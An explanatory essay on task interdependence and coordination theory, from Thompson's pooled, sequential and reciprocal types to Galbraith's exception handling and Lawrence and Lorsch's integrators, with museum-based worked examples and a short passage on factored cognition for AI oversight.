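# Task Interdependence and Coordination Theory: When Divided Work Needs Managers

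## The question and the basic terms

Task interdependence is the extent to which one piece of work depends on how, or when, somebody does another. Splitting a job among several people nearly always creates some interdependence, so somebody or something has to coordinate the pieces. Organization theorists have long held that the kind of interdependence determines the kind of coordination. Some jobs need only a list of instructions, while others need a manager, meaning a person or process that has more information about the whole job than the workers do and may divide the work, assign it, combine the results or change the plan. Researchers first developed this idea for firms and their departments, and later applied it to crowds of strangers working online. The question of when divided work needs a manager now also arises for groups of AI programs that divide a problem among themselves.

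Crowds did very well at some jobs and failed at others. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes how about 100,000 volunteers sorted close to 900,000 objects from a survey of the northern sky by shape. Each volunteer read a short tutorial, had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly, and then placed images one at a time into one of six categories. No volunteer needed to know what any other had chosen. Each galaxy received about 38 classifications on average. The astronomers removed 36 suspicious accounts, and software counted the remaining votes. On the samples that professionals had also classified, the results were consistent with theirs. By comparison, three people inspected about 2,500 galaxies for one expert catalogue of the time.

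Crowds could also edit prose. Soylent, a Microsoft Word add-on by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, sent a writer's text to paid workers, who cut it to 85% of its original length on average. Kittur (2015), in a commentary printed with the paper, pointed out that no worker had to edit, or even read, the whole article. He also repeated the designers' acknowledgment that changes to a large area of text, or to separate but related areas, could turn out badly.

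Valentine, Retelny and colleagues wrote in *Flash Organizations* (2017) that open-ended goals such as invention and engineering remained "largely out of reach" for crowds. Building software from a rough idea was one such goal. Retelny made the same distinction in *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations* (2017), contrasting shortening text and labeling images with developing a website.

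Skill is half of Retelny's explanation for this, since almost anyone can tell a spiral from an ellipse and few people can program. But skilled people could also be hired online, and Valentine and colleagues report that when they gave experts a fixed sequence of tasks, open-ended projects kept failing because nobody could break the goals down fully in advance. They were describing a pilot and ran no controlled comparison, but their report suggests that part of the trouble lay in how the pieces of the work depended on one another.

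### Microtasks, workflows and dependencies

Division of labor means splitting a job among several people. Adam Smith gave the classic account of its benefits, and *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) restates them for online work: more people can work at once, they can specialize, and they lose less time switching between tasks. But somebody has to decide how to divide the job, and the pieces have to fit together at the end.

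A microtask is a short, self-contained job that a worker can do without knowing the project it belongs to. Examples include classifying a galaxy and judging whether a shortened sentence keeps its meaning. People post such jobs for small payments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where one may take only seconds. Because the worker needs no background, anyone can do the job, and the person who posts it can give it to several people and take the majority answer. This helps filter out bad work on Mechanical Turk, where Kittur and colleagues estimate that 30% or more of submissions may be of low quality. Voting works less well for an essay or a design, because two good answers can differ. Lintott and colleagues warn that even when classifying galaxies, people can agree on a wrong answer.

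A workflow is a sequence of tasks and handoffs that somebody fixes before the work begins. In the crowdsourcing system Soylent, some workers marked passages that needed attention, others rewrote those passages, and a last group filtered out the bad rewrites. The designers wrote the sequence once, and software ran it for every user. Programmers now build similar sequences, called chains, out of calls to large language models, the AI systems that produce text. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveys 107 papers on crowdsourcing and LLM chains and argues that chains deal with a model's errors much as crowd workflows deal with human ones.

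A dependency exists between two activities when how or when people do one constrains the other. For example, someone must mark a passage before anyone can rewrite it. Kittur and colleagues describe an article whose writers must settle its structure before they can write the sections. They add that one person may be unable to list all the subtasks beforehand, and that the subtasks may change as the work goes on. A workflow has steps for the dependencies its designer knew about, but not for those that emerge during the work.

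### One job in three versions

Suppose a museum wants 100 photograph captions translated into Spanish. A hundred translators can each take one. Somebody has to assign every caption to exactly one translator and collect the results. A delay on caption 41 doesn't affect the translator of caption 42. The translators need a few common rules, such as how to write dates and whether to translate street names, but they have no reason to talk to each other.

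Now suppose the museum has recordings of elderly residents talking about the photographs and wants a printed booklet in Spanish. One worker transcribes the recordings, another translates the transcripts and another typesets the translation. The translator cannot start on a recording until its transcript arrives, and a name the transcriber misheard will go into print unless somebody catches it. This job needs an order, a timetable and an agreement on what each worker hands over, such as a text file that names the speakers and puts doubtful words in brackets. The three workers then still don't need to meet, as long as the work moves in one direction. But if the Spanish text is a fifth too long for the booklet, the typesetter has to go back to the translator, a step that isn't in the timetable.

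Finally, suppose that the museum wants an app that will "bring the photographs to life" but has no clearer idea than that. One worker designs the screens and another the database. The screen designer wants visitors to browse by family, so the database has to record families. The database designer then finds that a third of the photographs have no names attached. Browsing by family would hide them, so the screen designer switches to sorting by street, which the database does not yet record. Neither designer can finish and hand over to the other. They have to keep each other informed as they work, or somebody who can see both halves has to decide for them. Then the museum tries out a draft and learns that visitors mostly want to add their own photographs, so both halves have to change again.

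James Thompson, an organization theorist, gave the three patterns their standard names in 1967: pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. The amount of coordination needed has little to do with the number of workers. Two app designers need far more of it than a hundred translators. The app also has two problems that can occur separately. Its screens and database constrain each other, and its owner doesn't know what it wants. A precise brief would solve the second problem but not the first. Conversely, the museum could disrupt the translation by changing its mind about the tone of the captions halfway through, even though the parts of that job hardly depend on each other.

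### What a manager does, and what can take a manager's place

People who say that a project needs a manager can mean that somebody must do one of three things. The first is to divide the work and assign the pieces. The second is to integrate the results, which includes noticing when two finished pieces conflict and making them consistent. The third is to revise the plan once work has begun, by changing the division, the order or the goal. The captions must be divided but need almost no integration. The app needs all three kinds of work, and its plan needs repeated revision.

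It also matters when a manager does this work. The Galaxy Zoo volunteers could work without a manager because the astronomers had already done much of the managing when they chose the images, fixed the six categories and decided that each volunteer would judge one galaxy at a time. Nobody could do that much of the managing in advance for the museum's app, because people only learn the facts that should shape the plan as they build it.

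Without a manager, people can coordinate their work in three main ways. One is to follow a fixed rule. A first-come, first-served queue can assign tasks, and a majority vote can combine answers. Rules can even replace conversation, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and each steers to the right, an example that Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov take from game theory in *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (2012). *Coordination* (2017), an encyclopedia entry by Rice, Zackrison and Seibold, counts manuals, budgets and plans among the "stored" means of coordination, and notes that these are only as good as people's ability to find, understand and use them. The entry adds that routines save people from having to interact, but also make an organization less flexible and can prolong bad habits.

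A well-designed interface, meaning an agreement about what one part of a job may expect from another, can also take the place of a manager. The museum's two designers could write down every request the screens may send to the database and the form of each response. Either designer could then rebuild their own half without consulting the other. This replaces a good deal of integration, but only if they chose the right requests. If they had agreed on browsing by family, both could have followed the agreement perfectly and still produced an app that hid a third of the collection. Gulati and colleagues list badly specified interfaces among the design faults that make coordination fail, along with dividing a task in the wrong places and giving a piece to someone ill equipped for it.

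The remaining candidate is direct talk among peers, which Thompson called mutual adjustment. People exchange new information while the work is under way. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from direction from outside the group. Talk handles surprises better than any rule written beforehand, and peers who talk can revise a plan as well as carry it out. But the number of pairs who might need to talk grows quickly with group size. Two workers form one pair, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950, so the members of a large group cannot all consult one another. Workers also need to know enough to see what is at stake. Valentine and colleagues note that crowd workers often lacked the context to invent correct new steps themselves, and made inconsistent or illogical changes.

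These substitutes can replace some parts of a manager's work more easily than others. Rules and interfaces can replace much of the dividing and integrating if somebody foresaw what the work would require. It is harder to use them to revise the plan, because plans usually need revising when something unforeseen happens.

### Coordination and cooperation

Another reason to want a boss is that workers may not do what they promised. Gulati and colleagues separate this problem of cooperation from the problem of coordination in a review of alliances between firms. Some studies report that well over 50% of such alliances fail. Most research, they argue, blamed these failures on poor cooperation, in which the partners' interests diverged and one of them held back effort or claimed more than its share. Coordination, by contrast, is "the deliberate and orderly alignment or adjustment of partners' actions"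 toward goals they have set together. It can fail even when partners want exactly the same thing. They may leave out a crucial activity, put people or money in the wrong place at the wrong time, or carry out activities that were meant to complement each other but do not.

Gulati and colleagues trace such failures partly to the limits of human attention. People who divide a task tend to think too narrowly about its parts and underestimate how much those parts affect one another. Clashing habits and rigid structures in the partner organizations add to the problem. In the museum's case, a database designer who takes the money and does nothing has failed to cooperate, and a better contract might help. If both designers work hard but their halves do not fit, a bonus will not make them fit.

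In these terms, whether divided work needs a manager is a question about coordination, and it is clearest if one assumes that everyone involved wants the job done. In practice, motivation and coordination are harder to separate. A majority vote among crowd workers, for example, catches both cheating and honest mistakes. Good coordination also does not guarantee a good result. Rice and colleagues warn against measuring coordination by results, since a group may work together smoothly toward a goal that its organization never wanted.

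### Factored cognition

AI safety researchers have also hoped to cut hard work into small, separate pieces, an approach called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, by the machine learning lab Ought, explains it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The approach was meant to solve a problem of supervision. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, said in a talk that developers knew how to train an AI system when they had a clear measure of success or could easily judge its output, but that a question such as whether to have a certain medical procedure offers neither. The difficulty grows if the system becomes more capable than the people who check it. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the general aim, called scalable oversight, as letting relatively weak overseers supervise complex tasks using signals that are easy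 to judge. If people could cut a hard question into questions small enough to check one by one, they might be able to vouch for an answer they could never have found themselves. An idealized scheme called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", takes this to its limit. Much depends on how independent the subquestions are, which Ought's definition leaves open with the word "mostly". The method would suit subquestions that resemble the museum's captions. But if they resemble its screens and database, every small answer may pass its check while the whole is still wrong, and a person who sees only one piece at a time has no way to notice.

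## Thompson's three kinds of interdependence, 1967 to 1976

James March and Herbert Simon had already distinguished two ways to coordinate work in *Organizations* (1958). People can coordinate by program, following steps or a schedule set beforehand, or by feedback, passing on new information as they work and adjusting to it. The people making the museum's booklet could follow a program until the Spanish text came out too long for its pages. Then the typesetter and the translator had to coordinate by feedback. March and Simon proposed that the more stable and predictable an organization's situation is, the more it relies on programs, as Staudenmayer recounts in *Managing Multiple Interdependencies in Large Scale Software Development Projects* (1997).

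March and Simon's contrast depends on how predictable the work is. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), Thompson also asked who needs whose output. He answered largely by reasoning. According to Miner, in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, March and Simon based their propositions on the empirical research of the time, while Thompson's 59 numbered and 34 subsidiary propositions were conceptual. He illustrated them with examples but did not test them.

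### Three kinds and three ways to coordinate

The museum's captions, booklet and app correspond to Thompson's pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. Thompson was writing about the units of an organization, and at that scale even pooled interdependence matters. A large company's product divisions can do their daily work without regard to one another, but a bad enough loss in one could bring down the company they all rely on. Interdependence is sequential when one unit's output is another's input, and reciprocal when each unit's output is an input for the other.

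Thompson matched each kind with a way to coordinate. For pooled interdependence he proposed standardization, or rules and routines that keep each unit's actions consistent with those of the others. For sequential interdependence he proposed a plan, such as a shared schedule. For reciprocal interdependence he proposed mutual adjustment, which is close to what March and Simon had called feedback.

The kinds are cumulative. Two units that depend on each other reciprocally also hand work over in each direction, and both still contribute to the same organization, so they need all three kinds of coordination. The museum's two app designers have to talk, but they also need a launch date and a common rule for naming files. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, compare Thompson's classification to a Guttman scale, on which anything that reaches a higher step has also passed the lower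 ones.

Coordination takes more effort along the scale because people have to respond to one another more often. In pooled work, one unit's actions rarely require another to change course. In sequential work, a change is always possible because a late or faulty delivery disrupts the next step. In reciprocal work, such changes are routine. Once a rule is written, people can apply it to thousands of cases with little further effort. A schedule needs new decisions when a step slips. Mutual adjustment takes workers' time whenever either side learns something that matters to the other.

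### Which tasks to put together

Thompson's classification became better known than the propositions he built on it. Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, note that his book still drew 154 citations in 1996 but that most students knew it only through references. One of the neglected propositions is about how organizations group jobs. It begins "under norms of rationality", so it describes organizations that are trying to be efficient. According to it, they group jobs to minimize coordination costs.

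Thompson's rule for grouping jobs, as Nickols (2019) transcribes it in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, sets an order of priority. The organization first groups reciprocally interdependent jobs in a unit that is local and "conditionally autonomous", which roughly means free to run its own affairs within limits. If there are no reciprocal links, it groups jobs that have sequential links. If there are no links of either kind, it groups similar jobs so that one set of rules can cover them all.

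Suppose the museum is preparing an exhibition with six people. A writes the wall texts and B chooses the objects. C designs the display cases and D designs the lighting. E builds the cases and F wires them. The two people in each pair have to keep adjusting to each other's work, so the pairs A-B, C-D and E-F are reciprocal. There are also two one-way handoffs, from B to C (a list of the objects) and from D to E (a lighting plan).

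The museum wants three groups of two. Suppose, for illustration only, that a reciprocal link takes 4 hours a week inside a group and 12 between groups, and that a sequential link takes 1 hour inside a group and 3 between groups. Pooled interdependence takes the same time in every arrangement, so it can be left out.

| Groups | Reciprocal links between groups | Sequential links between groups | Illustrative cost (hours a week) |
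|---|---|---|---|
| AB, CD, EF | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| BC, DE, AF | 3 | 0 | 38 |
| AC, BE, DF | 3 | 2 | 42 |

Thompson's rule produces the first arrangement. The second keeps both handoffs inside groups but separates all three pairs who need to talk. The third separates everyone from everyone they depend on, although some of its groupings, such as a lighting designer with an electrician, might seem sensible on an organization chart.

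These results depend on how much time separating a pair adds. With the invented figures, separating a reciprocal pair adds 8 hours and separating a sequential pair adds 2. Compared with the second arrangement, the first therefore saves 24 hours on reciprocal pairs and loses 4 on sequential pairs. If separating a sequential pair added more than 12 hours, perhaps because a late lighting plan would leave a whole workshop idle, the second arrangement would take less time and Thompson's rule would lead to the wrong choice. The rule rests on the assumption that separation does most harm to the people who need to talk most, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the definitions.

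By the same figures, a single group of six would need only 14 hours, less than any of the three arrangements. But the figures don't include the effort of keeping a larger group in touch, and six people form 15 pairs. Thompson's propositions give no maximum group size, so somebody has to judge when the extra effort of a larger group outweighs the benefit of fewer boundaries.

### Where managers come in

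Thompson's remedy for reciprocal interdependence was to put the people concerned in a small group and let them adjust to one another. A manager may have formed the group, but its members do the daily coordinating. Standardization and planning need somebody to write the rules or draw up the schedule. Workers in pooled work, who have the least reason to talk to each other, may therefore depend most on decisions made elsewhere.

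Hierarchy handles the interdependence that remains between groups. Suppose the lighting cables turn out to run through the walls of the display cases, so that D and E also have to adjust to each other. Pairing D with E would break up C-D and E-F. Thompson expected an organization to join the groups concerned into a "second-order group", again as local and autonomous as possible. The museum would put CD and EF together, perhaps under one manager, and leave AB alone. The director wouldn't need to get involved.

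For dependencies that still crossed boundaries, Thompson expected organizations to use committees if the links were sequential and task forces or project groups if they were reciprocal. Similar jobs in different groups would follow common rules, and liaison staff would connect the groups to whoever made the rules. Organizations that do unique or custom work would group specialists by specialty for administrative purposes and assign them to task forces for the work itself. The museum's electrician might formally belong to the maintenance department but spend three months working with the exhibition team.

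Thompson extended the argument to how organizations judge their units. A superior can check whether a unit coordinated by rules has followed them, or whether a unit coordinated by a schedule has met its quota. But when units coordinate by mutual adjustment, Thompson thought organizations judge each one by how much confidence the other units express in it. A manager outside the group is therefore poorly placed even to check the units' work.

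Later classifications have grouped supervision by a boss with coordination among colleagues. *Dimensions of Group Coordination* (Strack, Kolbe and Boos, 2011) lists several schemes that divide all coordination into two categories. In its arrangement of the management theorist Henry Mintzberg's scheme, standardization is one category, and direct supervision and mutual adjustment together form the other. A researcher who used only those two categories could show that a project needed people to deal with one another during the work, but not whether it needed a manager. Strack and colleagues prefer to classify coordination separately by when it happens and by how explicit it is. That helps with other confusions, but it still groups leadership with negotiation among members, since both are explicit and happen during the work.

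### Evidence from work units

Andrew Van de Ven, André Delbecq and Richard Koenig carried out the best-known early test in 1976. They surveyed 197 work units in a large state employment security agency, a US public office that handles job placement and unemployment benefits, to find out how the units coordinated their work and how much people depended on colleagues to do their jobs. They added a fourth kind of interdependence, team, to Thompson's three. As Rice and colleagues explain it, people in team interdependence act together at the same time, as in a sports team, whereas reciprocal work goes back and forth between them.

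Van de Ven and his colleagues distinguished impersonal coordination, such as rules and plans, from personal contact and from group meetings. Staudenmayer reports that where work was less routine or more interdependent, units tended to shift from rules toward personal exchanges and meetings. Daft and Lengel (1986) cite the same study as finding that communication within departments increased with interdependence. Both results fit Thompson's scale and an earlier survey of 120 units in a government employment security agency. In that survey, Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) classified units by how difficult and how variable their tasks were, and found support for dividing them into three types, which they called systematized, service and group.

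A cross-sectional survey, which records many units at one time, can show that interdependence and meetings occur together, but not that one causes the other. Interdependence may lead people to meet, but a supervisor who likes meetings may also draw people into each other's work until they depend on one another. Surveying a single agency has the advantage that all the units share an employer and a set of laws, but factories or software firms may behave differently. More importantly for anyone who wants advice, a record of how units coordinate does not establish that those that followed Thompson's pattern did better work. His propositions concern what rational organizations try to do, so the survey supports them as description.

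Evidence from other industries helps somewhat. Kraut and Streeter's *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development* surveyed 65 software projects and found that software professionals got much of their information directly from other people. These professionals also thought their projects made too little use of personal contact with people outside the immediate work group. Under Thompson's rule, we would expect trouble there, because a good grouping takes care of the links inside a group but leaves others outside it. Staudenmayer cites research on car development in which teams performed better when they overlapped their phases of work, communicated often and included people from several departments.

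Later work also considered how coordination changes over time. Adler (1995), in *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, studied how design and manufacturing departments fit a product to the process that will make it. He distinguished standards, schedules, mutual adaptation and teams, and considered each in three periods, giving twelve mechanisms. The periods were before the project, during product and process design, and during manufacturing. In his account, the most efficient mechanism is the cheapest one that can deal with the uncertainty about whether product and process will fit. Two departments may therefore need a joint team while they design a car door but only a schedule once the factory is making the doors, a change that the single label "reciprocal" would hide.

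March and Simon's contrast has since reappeared in economics. *The Demand for Coordination (2003)* presents a theoretical model of organizations that can coordinate beforehand, with rules and task guidelines, or afterwards, with communication and broad job assignments. In the model, coordinating afterwards brings increasing returns, which could explain why some organizations move away from rigid designs abruptly rather than gradually. Employees' discretion, more than the importance of coordination, limits how finely an organization can divide its work. When workers all follow the same fixed instructions, they can specialize narrowly and their work will still fit together, but it may not if each can adapt the job to circumstances.

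### How much interdependence?

Thompson's scale ranks the kinds of interdependence but doesn't measure how much they differ. Victor and Blackburn quote a question that McCann and Galbraith asked in 1981, whether three pooled links amount to more or less than one reciprocal link. With the invented costs in the exhibition example, separating four sequential pairs does as much damage as separating one reciprocal pair, but the scale doesn't provide that ratio. An organization that always puts reciprocal links first may break up any number of sequential pairs to keep a single reciprocal pair together.

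Victor and Blackburn proposed a measure based on what determines a unit's results. Reflexive control (RC) is the effect of the unit's own action. Fate control (FC) is the effect of another unit's action, whatever the first unit does. Behavior control (BC) is the effect of how the two actions combine, for example whether they match. A unit's dependence is then

(FC² + BC²) / (RC² + FC² + BC²),

which runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence. Units with only pooled interdependence have reflexive control alone and score 0. Adding fate control represents a sequential link, and adding behavior control represents a reciprocal one.

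Victor and Blackburn's example is a sales manager and a credit manager who each decide whether to approve an order from an unknown customer. The sales manager's result depends only on the credit manager, whose approval adds 5, so the sales manager's dependence is 25/25, or 1. The credit manager loses 4 by approving a risky order and gains 2 if both managers decide the same way. The formula gives the credit manager a dependence of 4/(16 + 4), or 0.2, although Victor and Blackburn print 0.33.

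The measure also separates dependence from conflict. Thompson had assumed that the probability of conflict between units rises in proportion to their interdependence. Victor and Blackburn imagine two managers considering two orders, one from a doubtful customer and one from a reliable one. For both orders, each manager's own decision counts for 6 and the other's for 3, so the degree of dependence is the same. The managers quarrel over the doubtful customer because one wants the sale and the other wants to avoid a bad debt. They agree about the reliable customer, so only the first order might need someone to settle it.

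All these numbers are a manager's estimates of what each outcome is worth, and Victor and Blackburn do not settle how accurate such estimates are. Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Staudenmayer notes that members of different departments see the same relation from their own side and may disagree about its strength or importance.

Thompson's definition also depends on direct exchange between units. Critics argue that jobs can be closely interdependent even when little or nothing passes between them. For example, two museum teams may need the same conservator in the same week. Shared resources later became a separate category in coordination theory. Epistemic interdependence covers people who must predict one another's actions to choose well.

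### Interdependence as a choice

The main objection to Thompson is that he treated interdependence as a result of the task and its technology, when it depends partly on how people design the work. The innovation scholar Eric von Hippel argued in 1990 that people can divide the same project in different ways and so change which workers have to solve problems together. If the museum buys display cases with built-in lighting, C and D no longer have to adjust to each other. Managers can also change what people are held responsible for without changing the work itself, a distinction Ruth Wageman made in a 1995 study of how task design and rewards affected teams in a large corporation. For example, telemarketers may share a sales target even though each makes calls independently.

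If designers choose the links, the survey results become harder to interpret. An agency that wants its staff to work closely together may give them both overlapping cases and weekly meetings. Overlapping cases and meetings would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. The objection also widens the manager's job, because a manager can ask whether the project needs a reciprocal link before deciding how to coordinate it.

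Staudenmayer found some evidence that projects do better when teams design their interdependence. She studied six large software projects at Microsoft and Lucent Technologies, using 71 interviews, on-site observation and project documents, and asked experts and senior managers at each firm to rate the projects. The teams in the best-performing projects treated the pattern of interdependence as something they could design. They worked out which dependencies mattered most and made important decisions early to simplify later coordination. Other teams did this within tighter limits or reacted to problems locally as they came up. Six projects cannot establish that the strategy caused the success, since an able team might both plan well and write good software. Staudenmayer presents the link as a hypothesis for others to test.

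Thompson's defenders can reply that redesign often moves interdependence without removing it. Von Hippel conceded that a new division of tasks need not reduce the total. With ready-made cases, C and D have less to discuss, but B can choose only objects that fit the cases, and A may have to rewrite the texts when a favorite object is too tall. Thompson also left organizations a good deal of choice, because his grouping rule helps them decide which links should cross a boundary. Once somebody has settled the design, the people doing the work have to deal with its links, so his advice on rules, plans and mutual adjustment still applies.

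Designers also have more freedom on some projects than on others. In Staudenmayer's cases, existing technology and established organizational structures limited what teams could change. A team that inherits ten years of software may have to coordinate dependencies that a team starting from nothing could have avoided.

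## Uncertainty, exceptions and integrators, 1967 to 1977

Two projects whose tasks are linked in the same way can need very different amounts of management. Boeing's commercial airliners all went from product design through process design, purchasing, fabrication and assembly to testing, and each step depended on the one before. In Thompson's terms this was sequential work, which a plan should have been enough to coordinate. But Jay Galbraith, an organization theorist who studied the company, pointed out in *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems* (1968) that the unit working on the new 747 had a more uncertain task than the unit working on the older 707. The more uncertain a task is, the sooner its schedule goes out of date, and the more decisions people have to make after the work has begun.

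Galbraith spent the next several years working out why uncertainty should affect an organization's structure. He wrote in his 1974 paper *Organization Design* that his guiding influence was Herbert Simon's theory of cognitive limits, which holds that people can process only so much information. Organizations face a similar limit because they rely on people to make decisions.

### From rules to exceptions

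Galbraith defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. Complicated work can therefore involve little uncertainty. Assembling a familiar watch takes many steps, but a worker with good instructions learns almost nothing new. Designing a new watch involves more uncertainty because the designers have to discover much of what they need as they go. The wider the gap, the more information people have to process during the work to reach the same standard.

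Organizations deal with the easiest part of this gap by writing rules for situations they can foresee. A situation that no rule covers is an exception. The worker refers it to a manager, who can choose a response that also suits the other units.

Referral works well while exceptions are rare. When they become common, managers can set each unit a target for what to deliver and by when, and let it decide how. For the 707 and 727, Boeing's central scheduling gave departments due dates that fitted their work together. Within those dates, the departments made most decisions themselves, using only local information. A department then has to refer a problem upward only when it cannot meet its target.

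Targets reduce the number of referrals, but organizations still use rules and hierarchy. If uncertainty keeps growing, units miss their targets more often, and each miss can disrupt another unit's schedule. Eventually exceptions reach the top faster than managers can settle them, so managers decide late or without enough thought.

### A manager who can settle 20 exceptions a day

Suppose a manager can settle 20 exceptions a day and each worker raises one a day. The manager can keep up with 20 workers, but with 21 the queue of unsettled exceptions grows by one a day. If the work becomes less predictable and each worker raises three a day, the manager can keep up with only six workers, because seven would raise 21. This is true even if the workers depend on one another exactly as much as before.

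Delays build up before the manager reaches full capacity, because exceptions don't arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model, where exceptions arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to settle, the average time between raising an exception and getting an answer is 1/(20 − n) working days, where n is the average number raised each day. At 10 exceptions a day, this is a tenth of a day, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. At 18 it is half a day, so the team of six waits an average of four hours for an answer, even though its manager can in principle keep up. At 20 the queue has no stable length.

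A second manager helps with exceptions that concern only one team. But suppose that each manager has six workers, and that a third of each team's 18 exceptions also affect another team. Those six go to a director, who can settle 20 a day as well. Three teams send up 18 and four send up 24. The director therefore falls behind when there are four teams, or only 24 workers, even if all four managers are keeping up. Adding managers below does nothing for the director, who receives the exceptions that need the widest view. (An AI agent that has to review every other agent's results can become a bottleneck in the same way.)

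### Four responses to overload

Galbraith described four responses. Slack resources and self-contained tasks reduce the need to process information, while better vertical information systems and lateral relations increase the capacity to process it. The table applies each response to a team of ten workers who each raise three exceptions a day. Without any of the four, the manager resolves 20 of the 30 daily exceptions, so the queue grows by 10 a day and reaches 50 after a five-day week. The size of each response's effect is invented.

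| Response | Assumed effect | Exceptions reaching the manager per day | Manager's daily limit | Largest team without a growing queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Slack resources | Looser deadlines halve the exceptions | 15 | 20 | 13 |
| Self-contained tasks | Exceptions fall to one per worker | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Vertical information system | The manager settles 36 a day | 30 | 36 | 12 |
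| Lateral relations | Workers settle two in three themselves | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Slack means having more time, stock or staff than the job would need if everything went to plan. A part that comes two days late causes no exception if the schedule allowed for three. However, slack makes deliveries later or leaves resources idle, and the burden sometimes falls on customers. Galbraith describes a rural medical clinic, from a comparative study by Rockart, whose patients each had to see several specialists. Nobody could tell which specialists a new patient needed until a doctor had examined them, so the clinic sent patients from one department to the next and let them wait instead of scheduling the visits in advance. The waiting lines kept the doctors busy, and patients put up with the wait because they treated the trip almost as a vacation.

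Galbraith also argued that if an organization chooses none of the four responses, it will get slack anyway. When managers can't process enough information to meet a deadline, the project runs late, and the delay gives them unplanned extra time.

Self-contained tasks give one group all the people and equipment it needs for a particular output. Thompson had recommended putting reciprocally dependent jobs together to reduce coordination. Galbraith argued that a self-contained group also raises fewer exceptions for the levels above, because it doesn't have to compete with other groups for specialists or fit into their schedules. Boeing could have organized the 747 around the tail, wing and body sections, which would have replaced one large scheduling problem with several smaller ones. The drawback is lost specialization, since each group may need its own expert or machine even if it can't keep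 either fully occupied.

A vertical information system gives managers more or fresher information so that they can settle more exceptions. One city clinic in Rockart's study, whose patients would not accept long waits, employed a central staff of 20 to book appointments from lists of every doctor's free time. But patients failed to appear, doctors had to leave unexpectedly, and the schedule became less accurate. On average, doctors were idle for 15 minutes a day and patients waited 30 minutes per appointment. The clinic then changed to a system that updated the schedule continuously and cost about $75,000 more a year. Another clinic tried instead to reduce the uncertainty by sending new patients a detailed questionnaire about their symptoms, so that it could book the right doctors before the patients arrived.

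Boeing also invested in information. After 1964 airlines wanted jets quickly and any delay meant lost sales, so the company could no longer allow as much slack. For the 747 it kept its specialized departments and adopted a central scheduling model with far more detail. Galbraith reports the judgment that the gains from specialization exceeded the expense.

Lateral relations let people in different departments settle a matter directly, without sending it up one chain of command and down another. The simplest form is a conversation between two managers. Larger or more frequent problems may justify a liaison, a temporary task force or a permanent team. Galbraith's book *Organization design* (1977) also covers integrating roles and matrix designs, in which one person reports to two bosses. In the worked example, the workers settle 20 of the 30 daily exceptions without the manager. If each exception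 takes two people 15 minutes, the team spends ten hours a day on them, or an hour per worker. Galbraith counted lateral relations as added capacity because the exceptions still have to be handled.

The clinic and Boeing cases make it plausible that these responses can substitute for one another. Galbraith considered the rural and city clinics both effective, although they used the same medical technology and handled information very differently. But he chose the cases to illustrate an argument, and no one compared the alternatives by running the same clinic both ways or building the 747 in self-contained sections. The theory also gives little help in estimating the costs beforehand. Rice and colleagues make a similar complaint about the whole tradition of matching situations to ways of coordinating. They note that it is unclear how members of an organization would identify the right mechanism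 and put it into practice.

### Departments with different outlooks

In the worked example, a manager needs only information and time to settle an exception, but people from different departments may also disagree about what a good answer would be. Galbraith separated the total uncertainty of a task from differences in uncertainty between departments. Total uncertainty increases the number of decisions, while the differences make joint decisions harder, because engineers who are used to open questions develop different ways of working from manufacturing staff who are used to settled ones.

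He took this second point from a study of American industry. In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) used questionnaires and interviews with managers to compare six plastics firms, two packaged food firms and two container firms. Plastics firms faced rapid changes in products and scientific knowledge, while the container business was much more stable and foods came in between. Lawrence and Lorsch's main claim is that a firm's economic performance depends on how well it meets its environment's requirements for both differentiation and integration, according to *Contingency Theory*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on a companion article about six of the ten firms.

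Lawrence and Lorsch used "differentiation" more broadly than its usual sense, the division of labor. Their definition, quoted in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, includes "the behavioral attributes of members of organizational subsystems", such as the habits and attitudes of people in sales or research. They compared departments on four attributes: how formal the department's structure was; whether its members cared most about markets, costs or science; how soon they expected results; and whether they put the task or personal relations first. A research chemist might wait years to learn whether an idea worked, while a salesperson found out within weeks. A firm was more differentiated the further apart its departments were on these attributes.

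Integration meant the quality of collaboration between departments that had to work together. Lawrence and Lorsch measured it by asking managers to rate the relations between pairs of departments. Departments with very different outlooks tended to get on worse, but the most successful plastics firms had both strong specialists and good cooperation. The less successful ones had departments that were too alike for their different jobs, worked together badly, or both.

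The best firms in the other two industries coordinated in simpler ways. The more successful container firm had fairly similar departments and settled most conflicts through the ordinary hierarchy. Its senior managers could do this because they knew enough about matters such as delivery and quality. In foods, the better firm relied on individual integrators, people whose job was to reconcile the work of specialized units. The leading plastics firms had departments of integrators as well as permanent teams drawn from several departments. A director in plastics could hardly judge a new material without the chemists, so it made sense to settle disputes at the level where people understood the details.

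Lawrence and Lorsch found that effective integrators had influence because colleagues respected their knowledge, not merely because of their position. Their goals and time horizons were roughly midway between those of the departments they were trying to bring together. An integrator who thought like a salesperson would find it hard to convince people in the laboratory. Effective integrators also tended to believe that the firm would reward them for the results of the whole product.

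Lawrence and Lorsch also found that the better firms relied more on confrontation to handle conflict. In confrontation, people bring a disagreement into the open and work on it until they find a solution, rather than smoothing it over or forcing a decision through. Confrontation makes sense when each side has part of the answer. If a sales manager forces a delivery date on a laboratory, the chemists' reasons for doubting it may never affect the plan.

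### How far the study can be trusted

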